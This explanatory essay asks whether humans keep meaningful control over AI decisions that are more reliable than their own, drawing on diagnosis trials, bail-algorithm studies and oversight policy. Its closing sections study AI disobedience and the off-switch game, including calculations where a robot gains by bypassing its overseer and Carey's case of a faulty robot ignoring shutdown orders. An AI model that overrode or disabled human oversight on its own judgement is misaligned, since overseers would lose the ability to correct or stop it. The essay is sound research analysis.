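# Can humans keep meaningful control when an AI decides more reliably than they do?

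## What is the conflict between refusing an AI decision and getting a better one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make, or help to make, decisions that doctors, judges, lenders and benefits officers once made alone. People often control such systems through a right to refuse them. For example, a patient can ask for a doctor, a judge can set aside a risk score, and a legislature can end a programme. This right protects people from the system's errors when it makes more mistakes than a person would, but when it makes fewer, refusing it can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what should happen to the right in that case.

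In emergency medicine, for example, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared the diagnoses of two experienced physicians with those of o1, a language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) made by the company OpenAI. All three worked from the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. At triage, when staff first sort arriving patients and know least about them, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians.

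Suppose the hospital let the model diagnose at triage and gave the better of the two physicians the power to replace its answer. If she never does, the hospital gets about 67 cases in 100 right, as it would without her. If she substitutes her own diagnosis every time she disagrees, it gets about 55, as it would without the model. She improves on the model only if she corrects more errors than she adds, and whether people can do that has to be tested by experiment. The dilemma is that a veto changes the model's decisions only when people use it, and using it may add errors. An unused veto may still be worth having in case the system fails.

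### What "more reliable" means

Reliability is how often a decision-maker gets a stated kind of decision right, measured on stated cases against a stated standard. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses it to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and limits on the harm of a failure, because average accuracy can be the same for a system that fails on one known type of task and a system that fails at random. That difference matters for control because a supervisor can plan for failures that always occur on the same kind of task. But people who claim that a machine beats doctors nearly always mean reliability in the narrower sense of a success rate, which depends heavily on how researchers measured it.

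The choice of cases alone can change how far an AI appears to outperform doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must ask for every further finding. The Microsoft system reached 80% accuracy, or 85.5% when configured for maximum accuracy, while physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reached 20%. These results don't justify expecting a fourfold lead on ordinary patients. In Boston, the AI's lead at triage was 12 to 17 percentage points, and it shrank as more information became available. By the time patients were admitted to a ward or intensive care, o1 scored 81.6% and the better physician 78.9%, a difference of two patients out of 76. A doctor's veto in that hospital could therefore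 reduce diagnostic accuracy considerably at triage but very little at admission.

Measuring whether an AI decides better than physicians also depends on how the right answer is defined. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* describes a test of seven models on 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, in which an answer counted as right if it matched the urgency level assigned by the hospital's own physicians. The best models scored 61.7%. Because this standard treats the physicians as always right, a model that judged urgency better than they did would be marked wrong whenever it corrected their mistakes. Brodeur and colleagues avoided this problem by having two other physicians grade all the diagnoses without knowing which came from a machine. But the two graders gave the same quality score only 54% of the time, so small differences in that study deserve little weight.

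How an AI compares with doctors also depends on which doctors are tested. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of 154 emergency patients in Zhejiang, China, the best model diagnosed 90.0% correctly, while junior doctors diagnosed 77.5% correctly. The two senior physicians in Boston differed by as much as nine points. A patient considering refusing the AI would want to know which doctor she would get instead.

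*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls such comparisons scientifically invalid, because doctors who must work from a written summary are playing on the machine's "home turf". This objection seems only half right for the Boston emergency cases. The text came from real, untidied hospital records, not textbook vignettes. But Brodeur and colleagues concede that clinicians also look and listen, and that emergency decisions often depend more on where to send a patient and what to do at once than on naming the disease. Their result is good evidence that o1 was more reliable than doctors at one task. Newer models have since replaced o1, so AI's lead at that task has probably grown.

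A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular person. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that the usual training methods minimise average error and that accuracy is also an average, so any rule applied to a varied population will misjudge someone. A patient may have a condition that hardly appears in the training data. The model may be too simple for the pattern, or developers may have trained it on American criminal cases and sold it to British courts. It may also lack a relevant fact, as when an admissions rule uses grades and degree subject but not years of relevant work. Human decision-makers have blind spots too, but these vary, so a candidate whom one employer overlooks may appeal to the next, while a single hiring algorithm used by many firms can reject the same person at all of them.

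A decision-maker that is better overall can still be worse for some people. Brodeur and colleagues tested an early version of o1 against the older model GPT-4 on 70 published cases and found that o1 did better on 17 and worse on 5. The same can happen when a machine replaces human decision-makers. If humans err on 10 people in 100 and a machine errs on 4, those 4 may all be among the 10, so that six people gain and nobody loses. With the same error rates, they may instead be four other people, so that ten gain and four lose. Still, a person who cannot tell which group she is in has reason to prefer the lower error rate, and Cen and Raghavan accept that the exceptions to a rule usually cannot be identified beforehand.

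### Who can refuse what

Three parties have a stake in such a decision. The decision subject is the person it is about, such as a patient or a loan applicant. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system, such as a doctor or a caseworker. The public acts through legislatures, agencies and regulators. Their powers differ in timing and reach:

| Power | Usual holder | When | Effect |
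| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out | Decision subject | Before the decision | A human decides this person's case instead |
| Override | Operator | As the decision is made | The operator's judgement replaces the output in one case |
| Contest | Decision subject | After the decision | Someone, usually a human, reviews it |
| Stopping the system | The public, or the organisation running it | At any time | The system decides no more cases |
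| Setting its goals | The public, or the organisation running it | At design and revision | A different idea of a good decision applies to everyone |

European data protection law contains versions of both of the subject's powers, to contest a decision and to opt out. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example of a contest, in which a bank's website automatically refuses a loan and the customer can phone to have a person reconsider. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that the same article of the law can also be read as a right to object to automated decisions as such, which is closer to an opt-out.

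One party can lose a power over an AI's decisions while another keeps it. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, refused three times to cover an injection that was part of his treatment, though his doctors sent more documentation and asked again. Magnuson learned only at the third refusal that an AI had made the decision. He had been able to contest it through his doctors, but he could not have opted out of a system he didn't know about. The government could still end the pilot programme. The story doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have judged better. In Utah, according to Fortune (2026), an AI system prescribes medicine with no physician in the loop. The operator can no longer override it, but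 a patient can still go to a doctor and the state can still withdraw its permission.

People and organisations can also keep a formal veto over an AI's decisions but be able to do little with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a supervisor who approves decisions she has no means of evaluating, and an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

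### Meaningful human control

If a veto can be empty, control may lie elsewhere. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) asks whether control means dictating what other things do or achieving what we want. A patient who mainly wants the right diagnosis might accept less say over what the AI does in order to get it. The best-known account of control that does not require human involvement in every decision is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in debates about weapons that select their own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. From this they develop two necessary conditions for control over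 a machine.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change with the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and with the facts that bear on them. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that sorted its test photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can therefore score well on tests without meeting the tracking condition, and the failure may show only when conditions change.

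Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The condition is not met if, for example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do.

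Neither tracking nor tracing requires a human to approve each decision, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that mere presence "in the loop" is not enough for control. The relevant reasons can be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's. A hospital system could therefore be under meaningful human control even if no patient may refuse it, and giving every patient the right to refuse would not guarantee such control. The account also allows control for bad ends: a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why we can blame her. Neither condition settles whether a person subject to a decision has any claim to refuse it.

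Later writers have found both conditions hard to apply. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, doubts that a designer could ever know all the relevant reasons and interests, and argues that facts about who caused what and who knew what cannot by themselves determine who is responsible. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition, and they cite Scott Robbins, who examines each word in the phrase. "Meaningful" can describe the control, the person who is fit to exercise it, or the things in life that we want to keep in human hands. The "human" may be a designer, an operator, a decision subject or a government, and the "control" may cover training data, inputs, outputs or where the system may operate. Two people can therefore both demand meaningful human control when one wants a doctor to be able to override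 the system and the other wants a statute. Liu and Xu want humans to keep both the power to set a system's goals and the final say over crucial choices. Of these, the final say is the one that could reduce accuracy when the machine errs less often than people do.

### The cost in a simple case

How much accuracy? Suppose a system errs in 4 cases in 100 and humans err in 10. People may opt out, and a random fifth of them do. The system then decides 80 cases in every 100 and makes 3.2 errors on average, humans decide the other 20 and make 2, and the total rises from 4 to 5.2. In general, if the system's error rate is *m*, the human rate is *h* and a share *q* of people opt out, the overall error rate is

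(1 − *q*)*m* + *qh* = *m* + *q*(*h* − *m*).

The number of added errors is the share of people who refuse multiplied by the gap between human and machine error rates, here 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 errors in 100. With the Boston figures for o1 and the better physician, the same fifth refusing would add about 2.4 errors in 100 at triage and about 0.5 at admission. All of the extra errors fall on the people who opted out. In the first example, the system would have made 0.8 errors among the 20 people who opted out, and humans make 2.

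This arithmetic assumes that people opt out at random, so that those who leave are no harder or easier to judge than those who stay, and the two error rates hold at 4 and 10. In practice, people may refuse because they suspect that they are unusual. The arithmetic also assumes that all errors are equally serious, so a missed heart attack counts the same as a missed sprain.

The remaining assumption is that each case has a right answer that someone can eventually know. That is often fair for a diagnosis, but less so for the decisions that follow it. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome remain human responsibilities however accurate AI becomes.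 Two patients with the same disease may reasonably choose different treatments, in which case there is no single right answer against which to count errors.

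## What happens to accuracy when people may overrule a better system?

Patients who opt out at random give up the system's advantage on all their cases. An operator who can override has a better chance of improving on the system, because she sees both the case and the output and can step in only where she thinks the output is wrong. Whether she succeeds depends on how good her reasons are, and a short calculation shows how good they need to be.

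### The break-even rule

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient is having a heart attack, overruling the system corrects an error if the system was wrong and creates one if it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override helps, on average, only when the system is more likely to be wrong than right.

If the system errs in 4 cases in 100, the odds that it has erred in a given case start at 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The doctor's own evidence then changes those odds. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier her evidence would be if the system were wrong than if it were right. Writing *m* for the system's error rate, she should override only if

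likelihood ratio > (1 − *m*) / *m*.

If the system makes 4 errors in 100 decisions, her evidence must be more than 24 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right. If it makes 1 error in 100, her evidence must be more than 99 times as likely.

Disagreement alone is much weaker evidence than that. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time and her mistakes have nothing to do with the system's. She will disagree with 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. If she overrides whenever she disagrees, only about 27% of her overrides will be correct. Most would still be wrong if their mistakes were related. When two parties give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the party with the better overall record must have been right in most of their disagreements. A less reliable person can therefore improve on a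 more reliable system only by accepting its answer in many of the cases where she disagrees.

The threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If letting the system's error stand is *k* times as bad as wrongly overruling it, the required likelihood ratio is (1 − *m*) / *m* divided by *k*. Suppose a missed heart attack is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, and 4 in 100 of the system's "no" answers are wrong. To justify testing a patient the system has cleared, a doctor then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. If the system's "yes" answers are wrong equally often, she needs a ratio of 240 to justify sending home a patient it has flagged. Letting doctors override the system only in the cautious direction would therefore do less damage than letting them override any answer. If a missed heart attack were 30 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold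 would fall below 1, and the doctor should test everyone the system clears, even with no evidence of her own. The system's developers should then move its cut-off, because it is in the wrong place.

The formula uses the system's error rate for cases like the one at hand, which may differ from its average error rate. If the doctor knows that the system errs on 30 in 100 patients with a rare condition, she needs a ratio of only about 2.3 for those patients. The rule becomes stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because the doctor and the system can disagree and both be wrong.

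### Broken legs, real and imagined

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the best-known example of evidence strong enough to justify an override. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. To outweigh a 90% prediction, evidence must be more than nine times as likely if he stays away as if he goes. A fresh fracture easily meets that test, since hardly anyone with one goes to the cinema that night. The formula may be good and still leave out broken legs because they are rare, so a person who knows of one should overrule it.

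*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly argues that judges should be able to override a rule when errors in the data or unusual facts make it unreliable. For example, a clerk might have calculated a defendant's risk score from another man's criminal record. But an operator who may override a system for such exceptions has to recognise them, and people often think they have found one when they haven't.

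The best field evidence comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could overrule it. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, so they could not justify an override by any other aim. The paper compares each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made at the same release rate, so that leniency does not count as inaccuracy. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the paper estimates this using the fact that courts assigned cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random.

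Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have used facts that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

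Some judges can recognize cases where they should overrule the system because they know something relevant that it doesn't take into account. To identify these judges, a court would have to measure how accurate their overrides are, because it could not pick them out from their CVs. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement.

A veto does not reduce accuracy if the system is no better than the person using it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk-scoring tool's recommendations in only some bail cases. Seeing them raised the judge's agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points, to about three cases in four, but did not change the rate of wrong decisions. The tool on its own would have done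 worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well without it. These results are consistent with the mid-Atlantic ones, because the algorithm there was better than most of the judges.

For doctors, the closest field evidence concerns written guidelines, which raise the same problem of when to make an exception. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Jason Abaluck and colleagues showing that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They also cite research by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

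### The control problem

Overrides can also fail because the operator stops paying attention. People who supervise a reliable automated system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or grow too hesitant to contradict it. Researchers call this the control problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of it in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial automation. If a factory installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, she argued, the human supervisor is in no position to say which of its decisions to accept. Even a motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the screen. Supervisors may also lose the skill they would need to take over.

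Errors become harder for people to catch as a system becomes more reliable. If a system errs once in 100 decisions, a supervisor who checks 50 a day will meet an error about every two days, and it will look much like the correct decisions. In studies of pilots, drivers and plant operators, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, because they trusted it less and kept checking it. Experts were as likely as novices to miss failures, and training helped little.

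From this, some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should not use such a system unless it is significantly better than a competent human. They reason that an inattentive supervisor catches almost nothing, so the public is exposed to roughly the system's own error rate. If that rate is well below the human one, the supervisor's inattention does little harm. If it is close to the human rate or above it, a machine that nobody is really checking has replaced an alert human. The margin matters because error rates measured in a test may not hold in use. Two alternatives are to use an openly mediocre tool, which keeps people alert, or to divide the task so that the machine takes only the parts it does nearly perfectly and the human has real work to do on the rest.

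Judges don't seem to fit this pattern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds frequent overrides and little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. Judges probably differ from plant operators because they still have to hear each case and sign each order, whereas operators mostly monitor the system. The studies in the review also used fairly simple tools, mostly in the United States, so they may reveal little about how judges would treat a system with a long record of being right.

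### What experiments show

People who can overrule an AI may accept its wrong outputs out of complacency or reject its correct ones out of overconfidence. To see which error dominates, and how much accuracy it loses, researchers have to measure the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that did so, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

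The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Compared with people working alone, people with AI did better (*g* = 0.64). Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The average hides a sharp split:

| Which was better alone? | Combination compared with the better of the two |
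| --- | --- |
| The human | *g* = 0.46 (a gain) |
| The AI | *g* = −0.54 (a loss) |

In one of the experiments, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the finding that only the skilled bail judges improved on the algorithm.

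The hotel figures also show that people who saw the AI's answer and could override it lost 4 points of accuracy, while a person who refused the AI altogether would have lost 18. If the law requires a human decision, letting the human see the AI's output will usually recover much of the lost accuracy.

The results varied a great deal between experiments, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students with no training in the task. The comparison also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because it sets the combination against whichever party scored higher after the fact, which favours a party that got lucky. But this bias applies to both rows of the table, and the first row still shows a gain.

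Nearly all of those experiments used AI that predated today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), so better models have not eliminated this loss. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI by itself.

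People can lose accuracy by overruling a system even when they have good reason to trust it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short personal stories were true. Each story came with the verdict of a simulated AI that was right either 89% or 54% of the time, and participants knew its accuracy. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but their adjustments to its ratings still lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.76. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true story is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

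Participants departed most from the AI's verdicts that a story was a lie, especially confident ones. Some of this may reflect a reasonable fear of accusing an honest person, since a false accusation can be worse than a missed lie. But that can't be the whole explanation, because making every rating a little more charitable would have changed neither the order of the stories nor the score. Participants must have moved some lies above some true stories in the ranking. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart from it further.

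In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people notice when a system's reasons are bad. The 320 participants predicted things like whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations from a language model made people follow its predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and accuracy didn't improve. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations in 2024. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but that is a correlation across very different experiments, so I put more weight on the controlled test.

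### When should the AI decide alone?

A doctor who perfectly combined her own knowledge with an AI's answer could never do worse, on average, than the AI alone, because she could always adopt its answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one reason why real people fall short of this. The doctor and the AI have often read the same test results, so if she treats its answer as an independent second opinion, she counts those results twice.

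In the model, both parties estimate an unknown quantity. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand (precision is the inverse of variance, so higher is better), τ_H the precision of the human's information and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. The expected squared errors are then

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

Human with AI: 1 / *T* + 2λτ_A / *T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

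The first term in the second line is the error the doctor would make if the two sources were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by their overlap. If τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1 and the overlap is 20%, the AI should decide alone once its information is about 3.1 times as precise as the doctor's. With 45% overlap, the threshold falls to about 1.5 times. From 75% upwards, the AI should decide alone as soon as its information is more precise than hers.

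These thresholds come entirely from the double-counting. Training doctors to separate what the AI adds from what they already know would raise them, as would designing the AI to report what doctors tend to miss. The model also leaves out other mistakes, such as the bail judges' reaction to a shocking case, so its numbers are better read as an illustration than as a guide for hospitals.

### Oversight that reassures without working

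Many governments require a human to oversee algorithmic decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents and argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Green thinks the policies can even do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong.

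In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. Where rules apply only to fully automated decisions, a company has an incentive to add a human who has no effect on the decision.

Dane County is a partial counterexample, because the judge's overrides there kept a harsh tool from making decisions worse. But the tool didn't improve decisions either, and Green would ask why the county should use it at all. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval. His argument is strongest against bad systems. When a system is better than its overseers, letting them overrule it may reassure the public while adding errors.

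One reply is that these failures are specific to arrangements in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined an alternative in which a human and an AI judge each case separately, and a second human, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks any tie. The AI is therefore overruled only when two people independently disagree with it. If two doctors are each right 90% of the time and all errors are independent, their joint disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. Under the break-even rule, that is enough to justify overruling a system that errs in 4 cases in 100, and the arrangement would reduce the overall error rate to about 1.7 in 100. It is not enough to justify overruling a system that errs in 1 case in 100.

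In practice, human and machine errors are not independent, because both often get the same hard cases wrong. Berger and colleagues recalculated results from ten earlier datasets, including diagnoses by skin and bowel specialists, as if the participants had worked in this way. Accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than when people received the AI's advice. Advised people who had first disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while independent tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, however, the new arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In the datasets where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, the arrangement narrowed the gap.

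Another option is to send people only the cases the system is uncertain about. Suppose it makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and 25 of those errors are in the 100 cases it marks as uncertain. If humans decide those 100 cases and make 15 errors, the total falls from 40 to 30. If they also find these cases hard and make 30 errors, the total rises to 45. A hospital would therefore need to test its doctors on the uncertain cases, since their average accuracy across all cases could be misleading. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work between them, though the studies they pooled can't show that the division was the cause.

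Referral removes the human veto in the other 900 cases, where 15 errors remain. The system will make some of these errors with high confidence, as did the program that recognised wolves by the snow. An organisation could still let operators override the system in these cases, but only when they can name a relevant fact that the system didn't have. It could also record how those overrides turn out. The doctor who knows about the broken leg could then act on it, and the hospital would learn which of its doctors tend to be right when they override.

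## Should a machine that judges better still obey?

In all of these arrangements, a human can overrule the system even when it is probably right. Designers could instead build a machine that evaluates each order and refuses those that look mistaken. Mirsky (2025) argues for such machines in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, using guide dogs as the model. If a blind handler tells a guide dog to cross a road while a car is coming, the dog refuses, because its trainers taught it to put her safety above her commands. Whether a machine should also be allowed to refuse depends on how much good its refusals would do and whether people can know that it is serving their aims.

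### A robot that learns what its owner wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out the gain in a simple model. A robot books flights for a traveller. A flight's value to her is a weighted sum of features such as price, duration and number of changes, and only she knows the weights. For each trip she orders one flight, and the robot books either that flight or another. Its only aim is to get her the flight that is best by her own weights.

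The traveller sometimes orders the wrong flight. If flight *a* is worth *Q*(*a*) to her, the probability that she orders it is proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/β). When β is close to 0 she almost always orders the best flight, and when β is very large she orders at random. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so the robot can still learn about her weights from her orders. If she pays extra for a direct flight nine times and then orders a slightly cheaper one with two changes, the robot can infer that she dislikes changes and that the tenth order was probably a slip. Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning.

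Milli and colleagues define two measures:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the order.
- Autonomy advantage is the average value of what the robot does minus the average value of what the human ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero because it does only what the human orders, so any advantage requires some disobedience. The best possible robot uses all the human's past orders to estimate how likely each set of preference weights is, then takes the action with the highest expected value. On average, it never does worse than one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

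As she gives more orders, the robot learns how much weight she puts on each feature, until it obeys only the orders that are right. If she picks her best flight nine times in ten, it will eventually obey nine times in ten. The robot can improve more on the choices of a human who chooses badly, but it also takes longer to learn from her erratic orders. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot's advantage rose over 100 rounds while its obedience fell.

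### One decision with an off switch

A wrong flight is a small loss, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision in which the stakes can be any size. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot again aims to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

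Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.96 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields, on average,

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 9.2.

If the human always knows whether the action is good, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision yields an expected 0.96 × 10 = 9.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, whatever it believes about the action's value.

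Now suppose she errs with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.96 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.04 × *p* × 10 = 9.6 − 10*p*,

which is better than 9.2 only if *p* is below 0.04. This is the break-even rule seen from the machine's side: a robot that errs less often than its owner does better to ignore her.

The answer changes when the bad outcome is much worse. If it is worth −1,000, acting at once yields 9.6 − 40 = −30.4, while waiting yields 9.6 × (1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 9.6 − 49.6*p*. Waiting now beats switching off until *p* reaches about 0.19, and at no value of *p* should the robot act alone. A machine that is wrong in 4 cases in 100 should therefore defer to a human who is wrong in as many as 19, because her veto stops most of the disasters and a needless veto costs only 10. With a human who errs 10% of the time, the choices compare as follows:

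| Value of the bad outcome | Act at once | Wait for the human | Switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 0 |
| −1,000 | −30.4 | 4.6 | 0 |

These figures assume that she errs equally often whatever is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* instead assumes that her errors become rarer as the stakes rise, and that she allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)). On that formula, a human who errs in 10% of decisions worth 10 would almost never allow a loss of 1,000, and waiting would be worth about 8.6 in the second row too. That assumption seems too optimistic about human overseers, whose attention can drift even when the stakes are high.

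For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the gain from waiting:

gain = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the chance that she allows an action worth *U*, π′ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what her judgement adds, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. A robot that is certain what she wants has nothing to learn from her, so it will bypass her if it thinks she might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first signals her preference.

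A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers would incur this loss if they tried to secure obedience by making the robot doubt everything.

### When the machine is wrong about itself

The calculation assumes that the robot's figure of 96% is correct. If the true figure were 90%, acting would yield 8 and waiting 9 − 10*p*, so the robot should wait for anyone who errs less than 10% of the time. A robot that still believed the figure was 96% would bypass everyone who errs more than 4% of the time. Its overconfidence would therefore lead it to ignore people who err between 4% and 10% of the time, when it should wait for them.

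Milli and colleagues also examine a different mistake, where the robot's model of the human's goals leaves something out. The flight robot might weigh price and duration without knowing that the traveller also wants to arrive in daylight. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked such features disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, making the robot more obedient than it needed to be, though it still eventually gained the full advantage.

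Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the traveller keeps ordering flights that are both more expensive and slower than others on offer, no sensible weights on price and duration can explain her choices, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. It works only if the first ten orders reveal the missing feature. If the traveller's first ten flights all happen to land at noon, the robot cannot detect from them that she cares about daylight.

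Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a fault that uncertainty about goals doesn't fix. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty robot still doesn't know which case it is in, but it rates the risky action higher in both, so it ignores the human's order to take the safe action and then her order to shut down. This leads to disaster in 5% of games, and the resulting loss, averaged over all games, is 2.5 per game, more than she can gain from the rest.

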